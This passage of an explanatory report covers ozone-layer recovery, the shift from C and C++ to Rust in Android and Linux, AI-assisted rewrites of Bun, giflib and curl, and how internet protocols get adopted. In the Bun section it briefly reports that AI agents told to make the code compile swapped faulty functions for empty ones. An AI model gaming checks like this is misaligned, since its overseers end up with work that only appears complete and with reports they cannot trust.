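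The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs last so long. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Scientists have finished the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

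A single year is weak evidence about this trend, because winds also affect the size of the Antarctic ozone hole. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades. At its worst the layer was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average maximum of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026). A year later, unusual winds produced a much larger hole. The NASA scientist Paul Newman, quoted by NOAA, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the banned chemicals as in 2000.

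The ozone layer may also take longer to recover than the 2022 dates imply. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the treaty exempted raw materials on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that emissions from these materials, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

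## Moving new code to memory-safe languages

No treaty limits the use of C and C++, and no government has banned them. Google still began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019, and the developers of the Linux kernel, which is the core of Android, began accepting Rust code in 2022. Neither tried to replace all their existing C and C++. They could leave most of it alone because memory flaws are concentrated in new code.

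### How Rust catches a memory error

These lines of C contain a use-after-free error:

```c
char *name = malloc(16);    // ask for 16 bytes of memory
strcpy(name, "alice");
free(name);                 // give the memory back
char *other = malloc(16);   // may get the same 16 bytes
strcpy(other, "mallory");
printf("%s\n", name);       // may print "mallory"
```

The variable `name` holds the memory address where the text begins. After `free`, the program still has that address, and C lets it read whatever is there now. A compiler may warn about an example this simple, but it will still build the program. In a browser, the call to `free` might be in another file, written by another programmer, and run only when somebody closes a tab at the wrong moment.

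In Rust, every piece of data has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner reaches the end of its use, the program frees the memory automatically. Passing the data to another variable or function normally passes on the ownership too, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old variable:

```rust
let name = String::from("alice");
drop(name);               // takes ownership and frees the text
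println!("{}", name);     // compiler error
```

Programmers often need to use data without taking ownership of it, so Rust also lets them borrow it through a reference. A reference may not outlast the data. At any moment there can be many references that only read the data, or a single one that can change it, but not both. This second restriction catches errors that are much harder to see:

```rust
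let mut queue = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &queue[0];    // borrow the first number
queue.push(40);           // compiler error
println!("{}", first);
```

If the list has no room for a fourth number, the program copies it to a larger piece of memory and frees the old one. `first` would then hold the address of freed memory. The same code in C++ compiles and may work for years. Rust's compiler rejects `push` because the program uses `first` afterwards. These checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. The compiler usually can't tell in advance whether a program will try to read past the end of a list, so Rust programs check for that as they run and stop instead of doing it.

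Older memory-safe languages such as Java use a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees data the program can no longer reach. This suits most software, but the collector uses extra memory and processor time, and it may pause the program at unpredictable moments. It also needs supporting software to run on, which is awkward when the program is itself the operating system. Vander Stoep (2025) explains in *Rust in Android* that Google uses Java and Kotlin for much of Android but did not regard them as substitutes for C and C++. Rust was the first widely used language to offer control similar to that of C and C++ without most of the danger.

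Some code still needs operations that the compiler cannot check, such as controlling a hardware device or calling a function written in C. Rust programmers put these in blocks marked `unsafe`, which allow a few extra operations and leave most of the other checks on. Inside the block, the programmer must avoid memory errors, as in C, but the label shows reviewers which code to check for them. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

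### Why old code gets safer

Programmers keep finding and fixing flaws in code that is in use, so the longer code goes without other changes, the fewer flaws it has left. Google (2024) describes the decline as exponential and cites a large 2022 study of open-source software that found the same pattern. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as Google assumed based on its own projects, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−t/2.5). Half are gone after about 1.7 years, and new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, or 3.4 times as many with the longer lifetimes from the 2022 study.

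Suppose a firm has added 4 million lines of C++ every two years for twenty years. Each batch starts with 400 memory flaws, and programmers find and fix half of the remaining ones every two years. The firm now has 40 million lines with about 800 flaws. The newest batch contains 400 of them, the one before it 200, and the oldest 20 million lines only about 24. Rewriting those 20 million lines in a memory-safe language would remove 3% of the flaws, while writing the next 4 million lines in one would prevent 400 new flaws.

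No firm can retrain everyone at once, so suppose that it changes over gradually:

| Year | New C++ (million lines) | Total C++ (million lines) | Memory flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 800 |
| 2 | 3 | 43 | 700 |
| 4 | 2 | 45 | 550 |
| 6 | 1 | 46 | 375 |
| 8 | 0 | 46 | 188 |
| 10 | 0 | 46 | 94 |

In year 2, for example, 400 of the original 800 flaws remain and the new C++ adds 300. After ten years the firm has more C++ than when it started, but 88% fewer memory flaws. Google ran a more detailed simulation in which the code doubled every six years and the switch to memory-safe languages took ten years. Flaws again fell while the amount of unsafe code grew.

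The phase-out of leaded petrol also depended on replacing old products with new ones. An old car without a catalytic converter kept emitting lead until its owner scrapped it, whereas old code improves while people are still using it.

The weak point in this argument is that it counts only the lifetimes of flaws somebody has found, and some flaws go undiscovered for a very long time. Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* describes a Bluetooth flaw that was in the Linux kernel for 15 years. Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, was speaking about a large number of flaws that people had found with AI. Better searching will remove flaws from old code faster, but attackers can search too. Low averages are therefore not a reason to trust a particular piece of old code, especially one that handles data from strangers.

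### Android's results

Memory errors made up 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 according to the security firm ThreatDown, and Google projected 36 for 2024. That would be an 84% drop in five years, so the share didn't fall simply because other flaws had multiplied. Better tools across Google don't explain the improvement either, because memory errors still made up about 70% of serious flaws in Chromium, where Google had only begun to change the language by 2024. However, Google was also making Android's old C and C++ code safer during those years, and thinks this may be why the results were better than its simulation.

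The difference per line is even larger. Vander Stoep, an engineer on Google's Android team, counted one memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. At that rate, the Rust code would have contained 5,000 flaws. Even if only its `unsafe` blocks had flaws at that rate, there would have been about 200.

One flaw is too few for a reliable estimate, but even if Google was lucky and should have expected five or six, the rate would still be only about one per million lines. Android's Rust is also newer than its C++, so people have had less time to search it for flaws. But Google estimates that they should find half of the flaws in under two years, so a few might remain undiscovered, but not thousands.

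Rust also seemed to speed up the work. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Google's Android programmers, many of whom write both languages. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes and needed about 20% fewer revisions. Programmers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. If this is right, new Android code may cost less to develop in Rust than in C++, whereas the substitutes for CFCs cost several times as much as the chemicals they replaced.

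But Google did not assign the languages at random. Teams may have picked Rust for new, self-contained components, while more of the C++ changes altered old code in which any change is risky. The comparison does not rule this out. The first programmers to learn Rust may also have been unusually able or careful, though Vander Stoep can point out that the two groups of programmers overlapped and that Rust kept its advantage as more people adopted it. These differences in code and programmers are far too small to explain the gap in memory flaws, but they could explain much of the gap in review time and undone changes. Google also has a stake in the answer, since it chose Rust and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to help Rust and C++ work together.

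The one Rust flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow, in which a program accesses memory past the end of the block it was given. It was in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, and Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on most recent devices, because Android's memory allocator, Scudo, puts inaccessible areas around large blocks of memory. The overflow ran into one of these areas and crashed the program. Not every manufacturer uses Scudo, and Google is trying to make it mandatory. Android's engineers added such protections because of errors in C and C++, but this near-miss is a reason to keep them even when new code is written in a memory-safe language.

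### The case for keeping C and C++

Learning Rust takes time, and connecting it to existing C++ takes extra work. Some C++ experts would rather make the old languages safer.

Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed C++, proposes safety profiles, which are sets of restrictions that programmers can turn on for part of a program. The compiler then rejects dangerous operations in that part. Teams could adopt profiles one file at a time without learning a new language. But the C++ standards committee left them out of the 2026 version of the language. Critics doubt that a compiler can catch most use-after-free errors unless programmers tell it how long references stay valid, as they sometimes must in Rust.

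Hardened libraries are already in use. They are versions of the standard C++ building blocks, such as lists and strings, with added checks that stop the program if it tries to access data past the end. Google found that these checks slowed its servers by only about 0.3%. They offer much less protection against use-after-free errors, which made up half of the serious memory errors in Chromium.

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, builds the checks into hardware. Every address comes with limits on the memory it can reach, and the processor stops any program that attempts an access outside them. Most C code needs few changes to run on such a processor, but hardly any devices have one. Fil-C, a compiler by the programmer Filip Pizlo, adds similar checks on ordinary processors, along with a garbage collector. It can make much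 existing C memory-safe with little or no editing. But some programs run several times slower, and every library a program uses must also be compiled with Fil-C.

Hardened libraries, CHERI and Fil-C all turn an error that an attacker could exploit into a crash. That is a great improvement for a web server, which can restart, but a smaller one for a car's brakes. Rust programs also crash on some errors, but the compiler finds many others before the program runs. Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) points out that memory errors are still common half a century after the first report of one, despite heavy investment in improving unsafe languages. This is a stronger argument for writing new code in memory-safe languages than for rewriting old code. If nobody is going to rewrite a large C program, a check that takes little effort to add may be the best protection available.

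Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, raised a different objection in 2026, saying that Rust "does not fix the logic errors", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on Rust, C, Bugs, and AI Patch-Checking Tools*. For example, a memory-safe program can still delete an account without requiring the password. Torvalds added that some of the kernel's most prominent recent flaws were logic errors, and that Rust's guarantees end wherever Rust code interacts with C. He is more excited about tools that check C code.

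Kroah-Hartman replied at the same conference that Rust would have caught about 80% of the kernel's past CVEs, most of which were small mistakes such as using an address without checking it. Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* quotes him as saying he would rather spend his time on the other 20%, the logic errors. The 80% is an experienced maintainer's judgment, not a count, and it includes mistakes other than memory errors, such as forgetting to release a lock. Both men may be right, since the flaws that make headlines aren't necessarily the most common. Auditors found many logic errors but no memory errors in Ubuntu's new Rust utilities, which is consistent with both views.

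Rust's memory-safety guarantees end where Rust code interacts with C. Android's Rust code works alongside a great deal of C and C++, yet it has had only one known memory-safety flaw.

### Rust in the Linux kernel

The Linux developers added experimental support for Rust in version 6.1, in 2022. In December 2025 the leading maintainers decided to keep it, according to DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* (2025). Linux Pro Magazine's *Kernel 7.0 Is a Bit More Rusty* (2026) reports that version 7.0, released in April 2026, was the first without the experimental label. Developers use Rust mostly for new drivers, the programs that control hardware such as graphics chips and disks.

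Rust is still a tiny part of the Linux kernel. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) puts it at 120,019 of about 31 million lines in version 7.3, or 0.39%. More than half of that is library code that the developers copied in, which leaves about 56,000 lines of their own, less than 0.2% of the kernel. But Linux Plumbers Conference's *Rust for Linux* (2025) shows that the amount of Rust in the kernel more than quadrupled in a year.

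These percentages understate Rust's importance, because some of the Rust code does essential work. Every Android app uses a part of the kernel called Binder to communicate with other programs. The kernel now contains both a C and a Rust version of Binder, and Kroah-Hartman says the C version will soon be removed. He also says the maintainers of some parts of the kernel will accept new drivers only in Rust.

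The kernel's Rust code received its first CVE in December 2025, for a flaw that could crash the system. In *Quotes of the week*, on the Linux news site LWN, Kroah-Hartman contrasts it with the 159 CVEs issued the same day for C code. But the kernel had over 500 times as much C as Rust, according to the counts in jhoblitt's *Lines by C vs Rust* (2026), an LWN discussion, so the contrast is weaker evidence for Rust than it seems. A longer period gives a fairer comparison. Kroah-Hartman's *C and Rust and Linux* reports about 13 kernel CVEs a day in 2025. At that rate per line, the kernel's Rust would have had about nine in a year, and it had one in three years. But most of the Rust was new and few people were using it. Until that December, the kernel's documentation warned that the kernel had no Rust drivers fit for production use, as Ojeda's *rust* (2025) shows.

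Several obstacles keep Rust out of the oldest and most central parts of the kernel. The main Rust compiler supports fewer types of processor than the C compiler most Linux developers use, so requiring Rust everywhere would end support for some older machines. The developers also want changes to the language itself, and Rust Foundation's *Rust Program Manager Updates* (2026) reports thirteen such goals, most of them in progress. Rust can also interfere with protections for C. For example, it does not work with randstruct, which shuffles the layout of the kernel's data so that attackers cannot predict it. In September 2026 the developers turned randstruct off by default on systems that can compile Rust, according to Kernel Dispatch's *Kernel config tweak improves Rust testing by adjusting randstruct default* (2026).

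Other projects are also adopting memory-safe languages only for new code. *Systemd Wants Rust in, But its Core Will Have to Wait* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the developers of systemd, which starts and manages the other programs on most Linux systems, now allow new programs in Rust but are not converting their existing C code.

### What governments have asked for

American agencies have relied on persuasion. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI asked companies whose software supports critical infrastructure to publish a roadmap by 1 January 2026 for removing memory errors from their existing products. They asked companies to begin with the most exposed code, such as code that receives network data. Products whose support would end before 2030 were exempt. In June 2025 CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) again recommended memory-safe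 languages and accepted that companies would adopt them gradually, starting with new code.

The agencies found that more than half of critical open-source projects were written in memory-unsafe languages, Cybersecurity Dive reports. But a company that published no roadmap faced no penalty, and Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, the officials who had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign CISA's pledge to build safer products, have since left the agency. They started their own organization in November 2026, according to *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA still argues for removing whole classes of flaws at the source, according to *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026). Nearly two months later, however, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026)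 described the agency as still recovering from major job cuts.

Google began moving Android to memory-safe languages because memory flaws were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. This was three years before the NSA first recommended such languages, so government advice cannot have started the change. Companies have since found other reasons to use Rust. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (Matsakis, 2026) quotes a report that Meta's engineers wrote twice as much Rust in part of 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, thinks the language is popular partly because its compiler catches mistakes by AI systems that write code. Government advice may have helped engineers who already wanted to switch convince their managers, but nobody has measured this effect.

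The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027 they may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

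The law does not require any particular programming language. A manufacturer can comply by keeping its C++ and fixing flaws promptly, which for an old product will often be cheaper than a rewrite. With a new product, however, the manufacturer has no old code to convert, and it will have to pay for years of repairs if it chooses a language that lets in more flaws.

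## The cost of rewriting old code, before and after AI

Experienced programmers used to advise against rewriting a large program that worked. A rewrite cost years of wages, and users got few new features in the meantime. Rewrites also tended to overrun. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes how this usually happens. A team allows nine months, but other programmers keep adding features to the old version, so after nine months the team has about six more months of changes to copy. The whole job can take more than two years.

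If each month of rewriting adds *r* months of work to copy new changes from the old version, a job planned for *T* months takes *T*/(1 − *r*) months. With *T* = 9 and *r* = 2/3, the job takes 27 months. If *r* reaches 1, the team never catches up. The team can avoid this by freezing the old version, but then customers wait nine months for new features and fixes.

Old code also contains knowledge that nobody wrote down anywhere else. A strange-looking line may be there because one customer's file crashed the program ten years ago. Someone who rewrites the program will probably leave the line out, and the crash will return. For all these reasons, most teams kept their old code, even if they had started writing new code in Rust.

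### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and it gets over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists the use-after-free errors, memory leaks and crashes that the team kept having to fix, even though it ran a memory checker on every change and fuzzed the program (fed it generated input) around the clock. Sumner thought that moving the 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they could do nothing else, and writes that the team would never have done it.

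Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 Sumner tried the rewrite with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, running as many agents in parallel. It went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Agents then went through every data structure to establish how long the program needed each piece of memory, because Rust's compiler checks this.
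2. As a trial, agents translated three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others reviewed it and a fourth made the corrections.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the remaining files in the same way, at a peak of about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet.
4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and agents fixed them one component at a time.
5. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and corrected the code until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

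Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, 11 days after the start.

The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to a C library that would free it a moment later, and then freed that memory itself. Rust's compiler had accepted this because it cannot check what a C library does. Sumner also had to supervise the agents. At first they undid each other's work, and when told to make everything compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty ones. He handled these problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

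Model use before the merge cost around $165,000 at list price, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Gergely compares this to a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier company. At that salary, three engineers would have cost about $500,000 for a year, so AI reduced the cost by roughly two-thirds, not counting Sumner's time. The time fell much further, from a year to 11 days, which also dealt with the problem of the old code changing during the rewrite.

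The main evidence that the new Bun behaves like the old one is its test suite. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks, and the team did not skip or delete any tests. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. Few old programs have tests this thorough.

Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its parentheses, while Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and its contents out of release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained a step the program needed, so a feature worked in debug builds but failed in release builds.

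About 4% of the new code is in `unsafe` blocks, about the same share as in Android's Rust code. Most of these blocks are a single line that calls a C library or uses an address that came from C++. Sumner expects the share to fall but never reach zero, because Bun will keep using libraries such as Safari's JavaScript engine, which is written in C++.

The Rust version seems to perform no worse than the Zig version it replaced. It is 2 to 5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks and fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, it used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the Zig version. Sumner works for the company that sells the model, so these figures also help promote its product, and the estimate of three engineers for a year is only Sumner's judgment. But at least one outside company, Prisma, tested the Rust version and found that it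 no longer had the memory leaks and connection fault Prisma had run into with the old one.

### Ubuntu's core utilities

Bun's agents translated the old code piece by piece, so they kept most of its structure and some of its mistakes. The uutils project instead wrote new Rust versions of the GNU core utilities. These are the small commands, such as `cp` for copying files, that almost every Linux script relies on. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, made the Rust versions the default in Ubuntu 25.10 and then hired the security firm Zellic to audit them.

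Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that the auditors found 113 issues, 73 in the most security-sensitive commands and 40 in the rest. They rated seven of the 73 critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*). Forty-four of the 113 issues received CVEs.

None of the 44 was a memory error, judging by the descriptions reproduced in *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026). corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* reaches the same conclusion about the audit and lists memory errors from the past few years in the GNU versions, which are written in C, including a 2026 buffer overflow in `pwd`. Rust therefore seems to have prevented the errors it is designed to prevent, although an audit can't prove that none are left.

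About a dozen of the 44 were race conditions, in which the result depends on what another program does at the same moment. For instance, the `install` command deleted an old file and then created a new one with the same name. Between those steps, an attacker could put a link to the system's password file in the old file's place. If an administrator was running `install`, it would then overwrite the password file. Rust's compiler can't detect this because the attacker changes the disk, not the program's memory. corrode adds that this mistake is in some ways easier to make in Rust than in C, because Rust's most convenient file functions look up the name again at every step.

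Many of the other flaws were odd cases that the GNU programmers had dealt with long ago. The command `kill -1` leaves out which process to stop, and the GNU version requires the user to specify one. The Rust version treated -1 as the process, which on Linux means every process the user can see, and tried to stop them all. The `chroot` command confines a program to one part of the disk. GNU looks up the user's name before entering that part, while the Rust version did so afterwards, which could load an attacker's code with full administrator rights. A newcomer could not tell from the GNU code that the order matters, but a line-by-line translation would have kept it.

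Canonical introduced the commands in stages. It used 25.10 to have users test them before 26.04, a long-term support release. In 26.04 it kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because of the race conditions, and users could still switch the whole set back to GNU. Canonical said that the vast majority of the issues had been resolved, but Funk, who works on the GNU version, found three of the published flaws in a fully updated copy of 26.04. According to heise online's *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0*, the developers then released a version that focused on security improvements following the audit. Canonical aimed to use only the Rust commands in 26.10.

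### Feeding both versions the same files

Google used a more direct check when it rewrote giflib, a C library of about 3,000 lines that decodes GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the project as a way to use AI to replace C libraries that other software depends on. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps. Gemini translated the code and kept the original function names, so that existing C programs could call the new library without changes.

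The engineers then ran both versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and compared the resulting pictures bit by bit. This method, called differential testing, uses the old library's output as the correct picture, so nobody has to specify it by hand. If the files were a random sample and all the pictures matched, the two versions probably disagree on fewer than one in 10 million files of that kind.

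Because an attacker would not send an ordinary file, Google also fuzzed the libraries for six days, in 200 million runs. This exposed two faults in the old C code. The decompressor mishandled an unusual case, and the library could write outside its memory because of an earlier repair. Outside researchers later reported the second fault, which became CVE-2026-26740, but by then Google was already using the Rust version. These faults also show a limit of differential testing: when two versions disagree, the old one may be wrong, so somebody still has to decide which is correct.

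People still had to correct Gemini's code where it was unclear which part of the program owned a piece of memory, especially where Rust and C met. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight. The new library is about as fast as the old one. Google has stopped running it in a sandbox, an isolated space that limits the damage from an attack. This shortened the longest delays, but it also removed a layer of protection if the code that connects Rust to C contains a mistake.

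### The rising cost of keeping old code

AI has also made old code harder to keep, because it can find flaws in it. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google regularly runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Over six months, the AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. A direct comparison of their reports gave an overlap of 25%, while separate experiments gave roughly 60%. Either way, the AI system finds many flaws that fuzzing misses, even in a program that Google has fuzzed heavily.

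Suppose the maintainers of a library receive eight reports of flaws a month and can fix ten. If AI tools raise the number of reports to 20, the backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 120 known, unfixed flaws after a year. AI can also write fixes. Bun's fuzzer passes the bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes, but a person then reviews them, so the backlog may move from fixing to reviewing.

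A rewrite reduces this burden only to the extent that the flaws are memory errors, and most of the recent flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, probably aren't. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), counts 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl in 2026 up to mid-November. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17%, compared with about 70% of the serious flaws in Chromium. Stenberg concludes that a Rust version would still have had the other 67. A faithful translation would copy them, and the Ubuntu audit suggests that a fresh rewrite might fix some and add others. Still, 14 fewer vulnerabilities in a year is a substantial gain if the rewrite costs little.

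Rewriting old code can now be very cheap. That autumn somebody used AI agents to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust for a reported $8,600, or about 5 cents per line of C. The work took a little over three weeks, during which curl's own developers made more than 200 bug fixes that the copy lacks. Bun avoided this problem because its own team did the rewrite and then stopped developing the Zig version. An outsider who copies curl has to keep up with the original for as long as it is developed, or persuade its users to leave a project they have used for decades. Stenberg also points out that the agents had unusually good code to work from, with extensive documentation and thousands of test cases.

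### Checking as the main expense

In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, announced a goal of eliminating C and C++ from the company by 2030, with one engineer converting a million lines of code a month. After news reports that Microsoft would rewrite Windows, Hunt clarified that this was a research project on tools for moving code between languages, and that Windows was not being rewritten in Rust with AI. Five months later, Sumner's agents exceeded Hunt's target rate by converting half a million lines in 11 days, or about 1.5 million a month.

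So writing the code is less of an obstacle than it was. ReversingLabs, a security company, quotes Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions as saying that the hard part of a migration "is rarely syntax". The hard part is preserving the assumptions built into the old code, such as which part owns a piece of memory or what happens after an error. Without good specifications, tests and human review, an AI system cannot establish what counts as correct.

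The American defense research agency DARPA has been funding a program called TRACTOR since before the Bun rewrite to automate the translation of C into safe Rust. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a tool that translates one function or data structure at a time. The tool gives the AI model the full text of closely connected functions, but only the signatures of the others, which are the lines that state what a function takes in and gives back. Intel found that leaving out the rest of those functions' code did not make the translations worse, because Rust signatures already contain what is needed for memory safety. Signatures don't describe everything a function does, so the tool also shows the model how the C program uses each function.

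Comparing old code with its rewrite is harder when the code is part of a larger system. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software, rewrote a piece of the Linux kernel that interprets incoming data, then ran the C and Rust versions on the same inputs. To run the C version outside the kernel, its engineers had to imitate the kernel around it. The original code counts how much memory it will need, then fills that memory in a second pass. A known flaw, CVE-2024-53104, arose because the second pass could write more than the first had counted. If the engineers had given the C code more memory than it could use, the flaw could not have occurred in their test, and the comparison could not have shown that the Rust version fixed it.

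How much checking a rewrite needs depends heavily on the program. An image decoder is close to the easiest case, since it turns a file into a picture and Google had millions of files to test. A hardware driver may behave differently depending on timing or on the device itself, and there may be no collection of past inputs to test it with. AI can help write tests and may eventually produce formal proofs that two programs behave alike, but people still have to decide which behavior matters.

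IFP, a think tank in Washington, has proposed a project called the Great Refactor, which would use AI to rewrite open-source libraries in Rust. It would focus on widely used libraries that have few resources and a history of severe flaws. These libraries would probably benefit most from a rewrite, but they are also the least likely to have a test suite like Bun's, or a maintainer with time to investigate every difference between the old and new code. A budget for the translation alone would leave out this testing and investigation, which is most of the work.

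## Replacing internet protocols that everyone must change together

A company can rewrite a program in Rust on its own, because its users only have to install the new version. Replacing a protocol requires computers at both ends of a connection to change, because a computer that encrypts its messages cannot communicate with one that cannot decrypt them. An organization that adopts a secure protocol early therefore has to do all of its own upgrade work, but gets little protection until the organizations it deals with adopt the protocol too.

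### The adoption threshold

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model adoption as a choice that each user makes separately. A user adopts the protocol when its benefit, given how many others already have it, exceeds the cost. Because of the network effect, each new adopter raises the benefit for the others, though by less and less as the network fills up. One formula they use for this is

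B(x) = ln(1 + (e^M − 1)x)

where x is the share of users who have adopted the protocol and M is the benefit to each user once everyone has.

Suppose that 1,000 organizations could adopt a protocol, that M is 5 and that adopting costs each of them 3.

| Adopters | Benefit to each | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | −2.86 |
| 50 | 2.12 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 2.76 | −0.24 |
| 150 | 3.14 | +0.14 |
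| 500 | 4.31 | +1.31 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | +2.00 |

The network is stable when no organization has the protocol, because none wants to be first, and also when all of them have it, because none wants to drop it. The tipping point is 130 adopters, which is enough for the rest to follow without any pressure. With only 100 adopters, the other 900 organizations stay out, even though all of them would gain if they moved together.

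A government or an industry group can push the network past that point by ordering 130 organizations to adopt the protocol. The others will then adopt it voluntarily, but an order that covers only 100 leaves the network stuck. The government or group can also offer a subsidy. A subsidy of 1 lowers the cost to 2 and the tipping point to 44 adopters. Alternatively, the protocol's designers can add a feature that is useful even to an organization that adopts alone. If that feature is worth 3, the first organization has a reason to start.

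Protocols that prove who sent a message have a higher tipping point. Suppose Bob's email program can check signatures, and an unsigned message arrives in Alice's name. If Bob accepts it, the signatures give no protection, because a forger can leave them off. If Bob rejects all unsigned mail, he loses contact with everyone who hasn't adopted signatures. If losing contact with all the other organizations counts as a loss of 10, and losing some of them as a proportional share of that, the tipping point rises from 130 adopters to about 820.

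Bob could avoid this problem if he had a safe way to check whether Alice signs her mail. Email now has such a system, in which the owner of a domain (a name such as example.com) publishes how to recognize its genuine messages. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) applies the same cost-benefit model to this system. In 2024 Gmail and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use it. Few businesses could accept losing access to all Gmail users, so a requirement from two receivers could have much of the effect of a mandate.

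### A fixed date for the ARPANET

TCP/IP, the set of protocols on which the internet runs, replaced an older protocol, NCP, by order. The ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department, had used NCP since about 1970. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch. Each organization had to write or obtain the software for its own computers, starting by 1 January 1982. During the transition, many computers would run both protocols, and relay machines would pass traffic between those that had only one.

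In March 1982 the Defense Department made TCP/IP its official standard. Any computer that had not switched by the deadline would lose access to the network, according to the Internet Society (2016). Staying with NCP would soon be useless, so an organization didn't need to guess how many others would switch.

Not every computer switched on schedule. BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority governance after TCP/IP cutover* describes how administrators granted temporary permissions to keep using NCP and published them with expiry dates. On 1 February 1983, someone tried to connect to every address in a recent list of the network's computers. Some computers accepted the connection, some refused it, and others did not respond. Computers that had not yet switched generally had until spring to do so.

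This method worked because one agency controlled the network and could turn NCP off, and because the ARPANET had only a few hundred computers. Nobody controls the internet that way today, so later protocols had to spread by other means.

### Why SSH spread quickly

In the early 1990s, administrators used a program called Telnet to control distant computers. Telnet sent passwords unencrypted, so anyone listening in on the network could collect them. After an attacker did this at his university, the Finnish researcher Tatu Ylönen wrote an encrypted alternative, SSH, and released it in July 1995. It had about 20,000 users by the end of that year and an estimated 2 million by the end of 2000, according to *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets* (Rosasco and Larochelle, 2003).

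They argue that SSH needed almost no minimum number of adopters to be useful. Most people logged in to only a few computers, often all at the same organization. Once an administrator had installed SSH on those computers, users got its full benefit, even if nobody elsewhere adopted it. Administrators also had their own reasons to want it, since an attacker with one stolen password could often take over a whole machine.

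Switching was also easy. SSH was nearly a drop-in substitute for some of the older remote-login commands, and many programmers wrote compatible versions. SSH also made it much easier to run a program on a distant computer and see its windows on your own screen, which gave people who didn't care about security a reason to install it.

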